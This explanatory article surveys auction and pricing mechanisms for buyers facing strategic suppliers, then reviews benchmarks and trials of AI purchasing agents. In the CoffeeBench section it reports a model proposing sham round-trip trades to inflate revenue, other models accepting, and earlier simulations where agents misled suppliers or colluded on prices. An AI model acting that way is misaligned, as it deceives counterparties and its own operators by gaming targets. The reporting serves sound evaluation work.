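| Average score | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Margin of error | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.061 |
| Score plus margin | 0.864 | 0.838 | 0.761 |
| Bid | 3.00¢ | 4.00¢ | 2.00¢ |
| Bid after deduction | 2.76¢ | 3.52¢ | excluded |

C has the lowest bid but is excluded because its answers are too poor. B remains eligible because its true quality could still be above 0.80. A wins and receives 3.52 + 0.24 = 3.76 cents.

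Provider A would have received the same 3.76 cents for any winning bid. If its estimated cost is 3 cents, bidding 3.90 would lose it the query and a profit of 0.76 cents. If its estimated cost is 3.90 cents, bidding 3 would win it the query at a loss. In a single round, a provider therefore does best by bidding its estimated cost.

A provider might sacrifice profit in one round to influence later ones. Rontogiannis and colleagues address this by assuming that providers do not know how many queries remain and judge each strategy by its worst case. Any query could be the last, so a provider cannot count on recovering a sacrifice. This would be unusually cautious bidding for a company. They also show that, if providers know the number of queries, then with high probability none can gain more than a vanishing amount per query by deviating alone.

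If all providers bid their estimated costs, nearly all queries eventually go to the cheapest provider that meets the quality requirement. The average payment converges to the average cost of the second-cheapest qualified provider. With the best setting, $\alpha=2/3$, the difference per query shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/3}$.

Rontogiannis and colleagues tested the platform using recorded answers from older Llama and Qwen models to questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each test simulated 70,000 queries and ran 30 times. They assumed that each provider's public price was 25 percent above its cost. The table shows results from the last pass through the questions and compares payments with the lowest public price of any qualified provider.

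| | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 4 | 9 |
| Qualified providers | 2 | 3 |
| Queries sent to the cheapest qualified provider | 97% | 96% |
| Payment, without forced exploration | 12% lower | 37% higher |
| Payment, with forced exploration | 10% lower | 51% higher |
| Payment in the long run | 6% lower | 71% higher |

On GPQA, the two qualified providers had similar costs, so competition brought the payment below the public price. On GSM8K, the second-cheapest qualified provider cost more than twice as much to run as the cheapest. The cheapest provider collects that whole difference in the auction, whereas users kept most of it at the public price. A user could compare the auction with the public price and take the lower, but providers that expected this would have a reason to raise their public prices.

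The platform learned slowly when a provider's quality was close to the minimum. On GPQA, it needed about 11,000 queries to exclude a model whose quality was only 0.037 too low. The simulated providers bid their estimated costs or, in further tests, deviated from them by limited amounts. The experiment therefore tests how well the platform learns and what users pay, but gives little evidence about how real companies would bid.

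The platform also assumes that each provider's average quality stays the same. In the example, A could switch to a cheaper model that scores only 0.60 and remain eligible for about another 7,500 queries, because its good record would keep its average up. Mean-based buyers have the same weakness, except that the supplier exploits it by raising prices instead of lowering quality. A platform could limit the damage by counting only recent scores. Rontogiannis and colleagues add that second-price payments may be vulnerable to collusion.

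### What truthful bidding costs

It is harder to make honest bids the best choice in every case, without assuming anything about how cautious suppliers are. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies this problem in advertising auctions. Each advertiser bids once, stating what a click is worth to it. The platform then shows one ad per round and learns how often people click on each. The paper requires that no advertiser could have done better than by bidding honestly, whatever the others bid and whichever ads people click on.

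The payments are hard to calculate because, in a truthful auction, a bidder's payment depends on what it would have won with other bids. Suppose a broker gives supplier A the fifth order because of A's low bid, A's brackets pass inspection, and A wins more orders as a result. To calculate A's payment, the broker must know how many orders A would have won with a higher bid. But supplier B would then have received the fifth order, and the broker never learned whether B's brackets would have passed.

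Under mild technical conditions, a deterministic rule for two bidders can make honest pricing pay only if it keeps exploration separate from the bids. Any round whose result can affect later orders must go to the same bidder whatever the bids are. A simple rule of this kind gives every bidder the same number of trial rounds, fixed in advance, and then gives all remaining rounds to the bidder with the best combination of bid and trial results.

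This slows learning. After $n$ trial orders per supplier, the estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the total loss over $T$ rounds is roughly $n+T/\sqrt n$. The loss is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, and is then also about $T^{2/3}$, compared with about $\sqrt T$ for the best ordinary bandit algorithms. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the losses are 10,000 and 1,000. The difference is even larger when one supplier is clearly the best, because the loss of ordinary algorithms then grows only logarithmically with $T$. Babaioff and colleagues prove that no rule that separates exploration from bids can achieve a loss of lower order than $T^{2/3}$.

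Regret here means the value lost by the platform and the bidders together, so payments between them cancel out. Nikhil Devanur and Sham Kakade independently found the same $T^{2/3}$ rate for the platform's lost revenue, using almost the same two-phase rule.

*Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) later reduced the loss by requiring only that honest bids are best on average over the platform's own random choices. The platform occasionally changes a bid at random and gives the bidder a large rebate when it does. This makes the average payment correct even though the platform doesn't know what would have happened otherwise. Regret is then as low as in the ordinary bandit problem, up to logarithmic factors. But individual payments vary widely, which a small supplier may not be able to afford.

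*A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (2017) presents a mechanism that does not use randomization. The platform sets the smallest difference between bidders that matters to it, and losses from smaller differences do not count as regret. A broker willing to lose a cent per bracket can stop its trials much sooner than one that has to find the best supplier.

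### Fixed offers under a budget

A buyer can make take-it-or-leave-it offers instead of asking for bids. A supplier that expects no further business has no reason to refuse a price above its cost, because its answer cannot change the price of the current order.

Liu, Chan and colleagues, in *Non-stochastic Budgeted Online Pricing with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study a buyer with a fixed budget $B$ that makes an offer to each of $n$ sellers in every round. The sellers' costs and the value of their goods can change in any way. The buyer sees only which sellers accept, and learns a good's value only by buying it. Each answer still gives information about several prices, since a seller that accepts 6 dollars would also have accepted 7, and one that refuses 6 would also have refused 5.

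Their policy chooses from a list of prices for each seller and uses these inferences to learn faster. Its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt B$, so the loss becomes small relative to a large budget. The benchmark is only a fraction of what a buyer with perfect foresight could achieve:

$$\alpha=\frac{v_{\min}}{(2-c_{\min})\,v_{\max}},$$

where $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values, and $c_{\min}$ is the lowest cost on a scale where the highest is 1. If all goods are equally valuable and the lowest cost is a quarter of the highest, the fraction is 57 percent. If some goods are worth twice as much as others, it falls to 29 percent.

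The same sellers take part in every round of this model, but they accept any offer that covers their current cost. The guarantee therefore does not apply to suppliers that refuse profitable offers to get better ones later.

### Reacting late on purpose

A buyer can discourage such refusals by waiting before it acts on them. If a supplier values profit in each round at $\gamma$ times profit in the round before, and the buyer ignores every answer for $D$ rounds, then refusing an offer today can gain the supplier at most

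$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

in today's terms, with profit per round scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a delay of $D=T_\gamma\ln(T_\gamma/\varepsilon)$ rounds, where $T_\gamma=1/(1-\gamma)$, keeps this gain below $\varepsilon$. The supplier then responds almost as if each round were the last, and the buyer needs only a learning method that tolerates small errors.

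Suppose a supplier can make at most 10 dollars on an order, and the buyer wants to be sure that the supplier never gives up more than 10 cents to influence later offers. If the supplier discounts future profit by 10 percent per round, a delay of 70 rounds is enough. If it discounts by 1 percent, the delay has to be 922 rounds, or about two and a half years of daily orders.

The simplest way to learn with a delay is to run $D$ copies of an algorithm in turn, so that each copy sees the result of its last choice before it chooses again. This can multiply the regret by $D$. Updating in batches often costs much less. Haghtalab and colleagues give a method for a seller that is looking for a buyer's fixed value, and it works the same way for a broker looking for a supplier's fixed cost:

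1. Suppose the cost is between 4 and 8 dollars. Offer 6 dollars once.
2. If the supplier accepts, conclude that its cost is at most 7 dollars. If it refuses, conclude that its cost is at least 5. The margin of 1 dollar allows for a small lie.
3. Before using this conclusion, spend the waiting period offering a price that earlier tests have shown to be high enough.
4. Test the middle of the new range, with a smaller margin and a longer wait.

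In the original pricing problem, the regret is of order $\log T+T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$. The waiting periods add little regret because trade continues at a safe price. Under the rule of Mohri and Muñoz Medina, by contrast, the seller repeats the price the buyer just refused. When the value changes randomly from round to round, the regret is of order $\sqrt T+T_\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors. Haghtalab and colleagues also give a version that tries several delays in parallel, for a seller that does not know how patient the buyer is.

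In this model, the learner also sets the price. A broker whose suppliers set their own prices should not ignore a price increase for 922 rounds, because the suppliers could overcharge it throughout. The broker can instead respond to current prices under a fixed rule, such as buying from the lowest bidder, and delay only changes to the rule.

### Steering demand to price-cutters

A shopping platform usually does not set prices, but it decides which offers customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that show a seller's offers to more customers as a reward for cutting prices.

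Suppose two sellers offer slightly different brackets. Each bracket costs 4 dollars to supply and sells for 9. Each seller gets 50 of a platform's 100 customers and earns a profit of 250 dollars per round. If one seller cuts its price to 8, it gains only ten customers, because the other 40 still prefer its rival's product. Its profit falls to 60 × 4 = 240 dollars, so it has no reason to cut. If the platform shows only the cheaper offer, the seller that cuts its price to 8 gets all 100 customers and earns 400 dollars.

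Patient sellers may still leave their prices at 9 dollars, because a rival can respond to a price cut with a price war that wipes out the gain from the next round onward. The platform can prevent this by rewarding the price-cutter for longer. For example, it could keep showing only that seller until the seller raises its price or the rival undercuts it by at least 4 dollars. To undercut a price of 8 dollars by that much, the rival would have to charge 4, which leaves it no profit. The first seller to cut can therefore expect 400 dollars in every later round, which even a very patient seller would prefer to half the market at 9 dollars. Both sellers then have a reason to cut first and to cut by more than their rival.

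Johnson and colleagues prove that steering rules can strongly benefit consumers even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude, and that the platform needs little information to apply them. In their simulations with Q-learning sellers, steering could help both consumers and the platform, but the gains sometimes required rules that depended on past behavior and treated sellers unequally. Such rules led to low prices by stopping sellers from taking turns and splitting the profit. Platform rules found by reinforcement learning have the same aim, but hand-written steering rules are easier to explain to sellers, who must understand a rule before it can influence their prices.

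### Brokers between two sides that return

*Bilateral Trade* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) studies a broker who sets one price for both sides of a trade. In each round, a new seller and a new buyer arrive, and the broker proposes a price $P_t$. The seller's lowest acceptable price is $S_t$ and the buyer's highest is $B_t$. They trade if $S_t\le P_t\le B_t$, which creates a gain of $B_t-S_t$. The broker wants to keep the total gain close to what the best fixed price would have achieved.

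How well it can learn depends on what the traders reveal:

| What the broker sees | Traders' limits | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | Drawn from a fixed distribution | $\sqrt T$ |
| Only who accepts | Also independent and smoothly distributed | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Only who accepts | Not independent, or not smoothly distributed | $T$ |
| Both limits | Change arbitrarily | $T$ |

A broker who sees only who accepts is at a serious disadvantage, because it does not learn how much a trade was worth even when the trade takes place. Competition among buyers can help, as in *Online Two-Sided Markets* (Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2025), where several buyers compete in a second-price auction in each round. The broker learns more from their bids about what buyers will pay, and the regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for any fixed distribution.

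Both papers assume that each trader appears only once. Answering honestly is then a trader's best choice, because it has no later trade whose price its answer could influence. The broker can therefore treat the answers as reliable data and concentrate on learning from them.

The learning problem seems to become easier when the same traders return. In *Searching for Optimal Prices in Two-Sided Markets* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), traders have the same private limits in every round. With one seller and one buyer, the broker only has to find a price between the two limits, and binary search does this with total regret that does not grow with $T$. But the search assumes that traders refuse only prices worse than their limits. Suppose the seller's limit is 4 dollars, the buyer's is 10, and the broker starts at 8. If both accept, the price stays at 8 and the buyer gains 2 dollars per round.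 If the buyer refuses, the broker concludes that the buyer's limit is below 8 and tries a lower price. At 5 dollars, the buyer would gain 5 per round, so it has good reason to refuse the first offer. The seller can refuse low prices for the same reason, and the two may miss many profitable trades while each waits for a better price.

In *Dynamic Service Fee Pricing under Strategic Behavior*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu study a platform whose buyer returns and plans ahead. The platform charges a fee on each trade and uses the resulting prices and quantities to learn how much the buyer wants at each price. The buyer can lower later fees by initially buying less than it wants. As in the model of Amin and colleagues, no learning method can keep regret low against a buyer that is as patient as the platform.

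For less patient buyers, Ai and colleagues use another form of delayed reaction. The platform revises its estimate of demand only after periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on, or about 20 times in a million rounds. A buyer that holds back has to wait longer and longer to benefit, so it soon behaves almost honestly. The platform does not need to know how patient the buyer is. The platform's regret is about $\sqrt T$ if supply is constant, and grows only slightly faster than $\log T$ if supply varies randomly, because the platform can learn from the variation how the buyer responds to different prices without further experiments.

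The sellers in this model do not act strategically, because the platform sees their offers before it sets its fee. Returning sellers could still raise their offers if they expected the platform to respond by lowering its fee. A broker whose buyers and sellers both return therefore needs a rule that gives neither side a reason to hold out for a better price.

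## What AI purchasing agents have done in tests

To show how an AI purchasing agent copes with suppliers that adapt their prices to it, a test must have the agent deal with the same suppliers many times and let its behavior affect their terms. Many tests lack one of these features. In Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment, each purchase was a single conversation. In the inference auction, the simulated providers mostly bid their estimated costs.

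Business simulations come closer to this problem. A language model runs a company for months of simulated time and tries to make as much money as possible, but suppliers often play a small part. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares its simulation with several earlier ones. In YC-Bench, the agent runs a startup and does not buy from suppliers. MerchantBench and RetailBench use real product data but have no negotiation. *Business Arena* (2026) has 60 scripted sellers, but they compete with the agent for customers. Most set their prices as a multiple of their costs, from 1.3 for wholesalers to 3 for premium sellers. One type raises its multiple from 1.65 to 2.5 at the peak of a shopping festival. This change is drift, because the festival happens regardless of what the agent does.

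In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, the agent runs a vending machine business for a year and negotiates with suppliers, some of which try to cheat it. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, so their terms can depend on anything the agent has said. But the replies also vary by chance, and Fan and colleagues point out that a persuasive agent can talk such a supplier into selling below its own minimum price. A good result may therefore reflect skill at manipulating language models more than skill at buying.

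Two other recent tests include counterparties that react. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six companies run by language models trade with one another. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoPathBench, which tests agents that trade an asset instead of buying from suppliers.

| Test | Counterparties | How the agent affects their terms |
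|---|---|---|
| E-Commerce Bench | 576 suppliers with a fixed bargaining program | Through its bids within each negotiation |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Suppliers played by a language model | Through anything it writes to them |
| CoffeeBench | Five other companies, each run by a language model | Through its offers, messages and past dealings |
| EvoPathBench | A simulated asset market | Through its orders, in half of the tests |

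### Suppliers with a fixed bargaining program

In E-Commerce Bench, published in August 2026, an agent starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online stores for a simulated year. Fan and colleagues based the benchmark's products and suppliers on data from Alibaba's shopping sites. They tested 18 models five times each. Most of the researchers work in Alibaba's Qwen team, which made four of the models.

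A language model writes the suppliers' messages, but a separate program sets every price and decides which bids to accept. Each supplier has a hidden floor, below which it will not sell. Its opening quote is on average halfway between this floor and a public reference price, which is a guide to what the agent can resell the item for. If the program does not accept a bid, it usually lowers its quote from $p_{k-1}$ to

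$$p_k=p_{k-1}-\lambda\,(p_{k-1}-r),\qquad \lambda=a-b\,\bar c,$$

where $r$ is the floor and $\bar c$ is the agent's average recent concession as a share of the price range. The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the type of supplier. The formula leaves out a small random term, and $\lambda$ cannot fall below zero.

Suppliers labeled "friendly" have $a$ = 0.302 and $b$ = 0.5, while those labeled "tough" have $a$ = 0.16 and $b$ = 2.6. If the agent keeps repeating the same bid, a friendly supplier lowers its price by 30 percent of the remaining distance to its floor each time, and a tough one by 16 percent. If the agent raises its bid by 5 percent of the range each time, the friendly supplier still lowers its price by 28 percent of that distance, but the tough one by only 3 percent.

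In one negotiation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was buying 50 packs of a remedy from a supplier whose floor price was 101.27 yuan. The agent offered 102, and the supplier asked for 131.44. When the agent raised its offer by 1.11 yuan, the supplier lowered its price by 12.52, or 41 percent of the distance to its floor. When the agent then raised its offer by 6.89 yuan, the supplier lowered its price by only 2.18, or 12 percent of the remaining distance. The agent bought at 116.74.

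An agent that always accepted the opening quote would keep half of the range between the floor and the reference price. On average, the models kept between 60 percent (Kimi K2.6) and 81 percent (Claude Opus 4.7) of that range. They rarely refused to buy. Only 73 of the 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, although the models also left some negotiations unfinished.

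### Prices on repeat orders

The agents often bought the same item from the same supplier again, which lets Fan and colleagues test whether they learned from earlier deals. Their measure, AnchorRatio, covers 8,647 repeat orders from honest suppliers:

1. Express each price as a position between 0 (the supplier's floor) and 1 (the reference price).
2. For each repeat order, subtract the lowest position the agent had already achieved with that supplier and item. Count a new low as zero.
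3. Average these overpayments over all repeat orders in the year.
4. Shuffle the order of the prices for each supplier and item 400 times, and calculate the average overpayment again each time.
5. Divide the actual overpayment by the average from the shuffled prices.

Suppose a broker pays 7, 8 and then 9 dollars for a bracket. Its two repeat orders cost 1 and 2 dollars more than its lowest earlier price, an average of 1.50. Over all six possible orders of these prices, the average is 0.83 dollars, so the ratio of the two averages is 1.8. If the broker had paid 9, 8 and then 7 dollars, the ratio would be zero. A ratio of about 1 means the order of the prices looks random.

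Sixteen of the 18 models had a ratio above 1, and the median was 1.37. Fifteen did worse than a random order by more than two standard deviations, and only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did better by that margin. The results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were consistent with chance.

The table shows eight of the models. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of the range each model kept, from the first half of its negotiations to the second.

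| Model | Final assets, thousand yuan | Share of range kept | AnchorRatio | Change during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 67% | 1.22 | −6.3 |
| Fable 5 | 805 | 77% | 1.57 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 70% | 1.04 | −4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 66% | 1.31 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416 | 71% | 0.83 | +0.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 265 | 63% | 1.51 | −8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 81% | 1.42 | +1.1 |
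| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 190 | 78% | 0.92 | −0.3 |

AnchorRatio measures only whether prices rose or fell over time. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the largest share of the range of any model, although its repeat orders tended to become more expensive. A high ratio can also come from small overpayments. Fable 5 has a worse ratio than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the published averages imply that it overpaid by about 4 percent of the range on a typical repeat order, compared with about 10 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Bargaining skill did not decide which model earned most, since GPT-5.6 Sol made far more money than Claude Opus 4.7 despite getting worse prices.

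### Why the agents did not improve

Sixteen of the 18 models also kept less of the bargaining range in the second half of the year than in the first. Fan and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the lack of improvement, which their tests cannot separate:

- The agent may have lost the record of its earlier price. When its history approaches 128,000 tokens, the software deletes the oldest part.
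- It may not have written the price down. It can keep up to 20 permanent notes, but the models used only 2.1 percent of their actions to manage them.
- The model itself does not change during the year, so it can improve only by reasoning about the records it still has.

Forgetting earlier prices does not explain every case in which an agent paid more. GPT-5.6 Sol had paid 103.11 yuan per pack for its previous 50 packs of the remedy. It quoted this price to the supplier, then paid 13.63 yuan more per pack, which added about 680 yuan to the order.

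The agent could have held out for 103.11. The supplier's program never walks away from a bid above its floor, so repeating the offer would only have taken time. If the supplier had kept giving up 41 percent of the remaining distance to its floor each time, its quote would have fallen below 103.11 after about five more messages. At 30 minutes each, those messages would have taken a quarter of the agent's ten-hour day. Judging by its published mix of actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used only about a quarter of its working time over the year, so it would usually have had time for this.

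Each item's floor stays fixed, and each new negotiation starts with a fresh quote around the same average. A supplier's messages may refer to earlier deals, but those deals do not affect its prices. The higher prices therefore did not come from suppliers learning to charge more, and an agent that paid more the second time had failed to use its experience. Its best earlier price is a fair benchmark because buying at that price did not make the next order more expensive.

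Purchases have one lasting effect in this simulation. Each supplier goes out of business after a hidden number of orders, between 10 and 20, and this happened 192 times in the 90 simulated years. Agents that had found a good supplier sometimes had to start again with another, which may have contributed to the decline in the second half. The closures cannot explain the AnchorRatio results, which compare prices from the same supplier.

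E-Commerce Bench therefore tests whether an agent can bargain and remember, but not whether it can handle the ratchet effect. A supplier that raised its next quote after an easy sale would make both tasks harder. The best earlier price might no longer be available, and an agent that insisted on it could miss a deal that was still worthwhile.

### Suppliers that cheat

About a quarter of the suppliers in E-Commerce Bench are fraudulent. Some won't go below an inflated minimum price and use a false promise to close the deal, such as a much lower price on the next order. When the agent returns, the opening quote is no lower than before. Others charge ordinary prices but deliver too few items or defective ones.

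Claude Opus 4.7 spent 0.1 percent of its purchasing money with fraudulent suppliers, the lowest share of any agent, and Qwen3.5-Plus spent 20 percent, the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18 percent with them and still earned the most. The agents often went back to suppliers that had cheated them. Of 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for items that the agent agreed to buy from the same supplier at least twice in the year.

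A purchasing agent may not learn that goods are defective until customers return them, which takes three to seven days. GPT-5.5 bought 12 smartphones at 720 yuan each from a supplier of defective goods. Less than three weeks later, it had sold four and none had been returned. It praised the phones' "clean return history" and ordered 20 more at 740 yuan each. Ten days later, customers were returning half the phones sold from that lot.

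Patient bargaining can expose some of the fraud. Suppliers with inflated price floors lowered their quotes by only 0.8 to 1.7 percent of the reference price each time, compared with 3.9 to 9.9 percent for honest suppliers. An agent can notice this difference only by making several low bids before accepting. Bargaining does not expose suppliers that cheat on delivery, because they lower their quotes the way honest suppliers do. The agents also did not get better at avoiding fraud with experience. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers accounted for a larger share of deals late in the year than early in the year.

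### Companies run by language models

In CoffeeBench, counterparties can remember the agent's conduct and change their prices in response. Two farmers, two roasters and two retailers trade for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximize its own profit. The model under test runs one roaster, buying green coffee from the farmers and selling roasted coffee to the retailers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five companies.

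A buyer makes an offer with a price, quantity and payment date, and the seller accepts or rejects it. There are no formal counteroffers, but the companies can send messages and try again. The agents have to find out for themselves that one farm delivers reliably, while the other produces more cheaply but often ships late or sends too little.

Sugiura and colleagues tested eight models, three times each. The table also includes a roaster that follows simple hand-written rules.

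| Roaster | Average profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | 28% |
| Hand-written rules | $3,163 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |

With only three runs per model, the small differences mean little. The gap between the top two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, is smaller than its standard error of about $2,100, and GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are only slightly below the hand-written rules. But the top two are clearly ahead of the rest, which Sugiura and colleagues attribute mainly to higher selling prices. They report that the best model also paid much less for its coffee than the others did.

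These results show that some models can trade profitably with companies that react to them, but not how much of the profit came from managing the farmers' reactions. A low price might reflect good timing, tough bargaining or choosing the cheaper farm. Tran and Yu's method of changing one decision in a copy of a running market could measure the farmers' price response directly. The winning model also dealt mostly with copies of itself, which may have made its trading partners easier to predict.

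Because only two farms supply the buyer, they might also learn to keep prices high together. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), competing models set prices ranging from near the monopoly level to the competitive level, depending on how the researchers set up the models.

Trading partners can also cooperate in ways that hurt others. In a further test, Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so both could report more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal of this kind, but other models often accepted. Sugiura and colleagues also cite earlier simulations by Andon Labs and Anthropic in which agents misled suppliers or colluded on prices. A company that judges its purchasing agent by a single target, such as reported savings, could therefore get dishonest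 deals.

### Markets that ignore the agent and markets that react

EvoPathBench, published in September 2026, comes closest to separating drift from price response. In half of its tests, the asset's price follows a path that the agent's orders cannot change. In the other half, the agent trades with five programs that follow fixed rules, and an excess of buy or sell orders moves the price. This effect fades over time, and a separate mechanism moves the price back toward the asset's underlying value.

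The agents use Qwen3.8-Max or Kimi-K3. The model stays fixed, but the agent can keep notes on the lessons it learns from one task to the next. Each agent goes through five learning tasks. In each task, it makes three trading decisions over 24 time steps and then sees the result. At several points, Lin and colleagues freeze the agent's notes and test it on new tasks. They compare it with an agent that uses the same model but keeps no notes.

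The main results show how well the agents learned overall. They combine the two kinds of market, so they do not show how much harder it is to trade when prices react. The table covers five methods in which the agent writes and revises instructions for itself. A positive number means the agent using that method scored higher than the agent without notes.

| Method | New tasks like the old ones | Tasks with different opponents or information |
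|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 |
| SkillX | +0.25 | −0.09 |

All five methods improved performance on familiar tasks, but three reduced it when conditions changed. The order of the tasks also affected the results. In one test with the same five tasks, SkillOpt scored 5.6 above the baseline in the original order and 3.9 below it in reverse, while SkillBoost scored 0.2 below the baseline in the original order and 5.9 above it in reverse. A purchasing agent could likewise learn different rules depending on whether it meets an unusually generous supplier first or last.

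Lin and colleagues also changed the market after three learning tasks, so that the agents' earlier lessons no longer applied. No method adapted reliably. None of the improvements after the change was statistically significant once corrected for the number of comparisons.

In one group of tasks, for example, recent orders affect prices especially strongly. After the market changed, SkillBoost produced new instructions that raised the score on the new task by 12.1 but lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.9. It rejected them because they did worse on too many of the earlier tasks. This safeguard is sensible when the old conditions may return. But if a supplier has permanently changed how it responds to orders, a buyer that tests every new rule on old cases may reject a rule that works better under the new conditions.

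Asset trading differs from procurement in other ways. The five programs don't learn, and the price depends on everyone's orders, so nobody sets a special price for one customer. The agents also make only 15 decisions in training, while a broker may buy from the same supplier for years.

### Purchasing agents in use

Results from companies that already use such agents are harder to interpret. A 2022 article in *Harvard Business Review*, written by academics and Walmart managers, describes a trial in which a chatbot from Pactum negotiated with some of Walmart's suppliers. It reached a deal with 64 percent of them and saved an average of 1.5 percent. These are Walmart's own figures for one round of negotiations. They do not show whether the suppliers raised their prices at the next renewal or had asked for more at the start because they expected to bargain.

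In 2025, Anthropic also had a Claude model run a small shop for real customers in its office. The model lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and it sold some goods below cost. The experiment provides little evidence about suppliers, because Andon Labs, which helped run it, acted as the wholesaler.

A company could test its purchasing agent on a randomly chosen group of suppliers, but it would have to track their prices through several contract renewals. If those suppliers start with lower prices but raise them faster than the rest, the first-round savings would overstate the agent's value.
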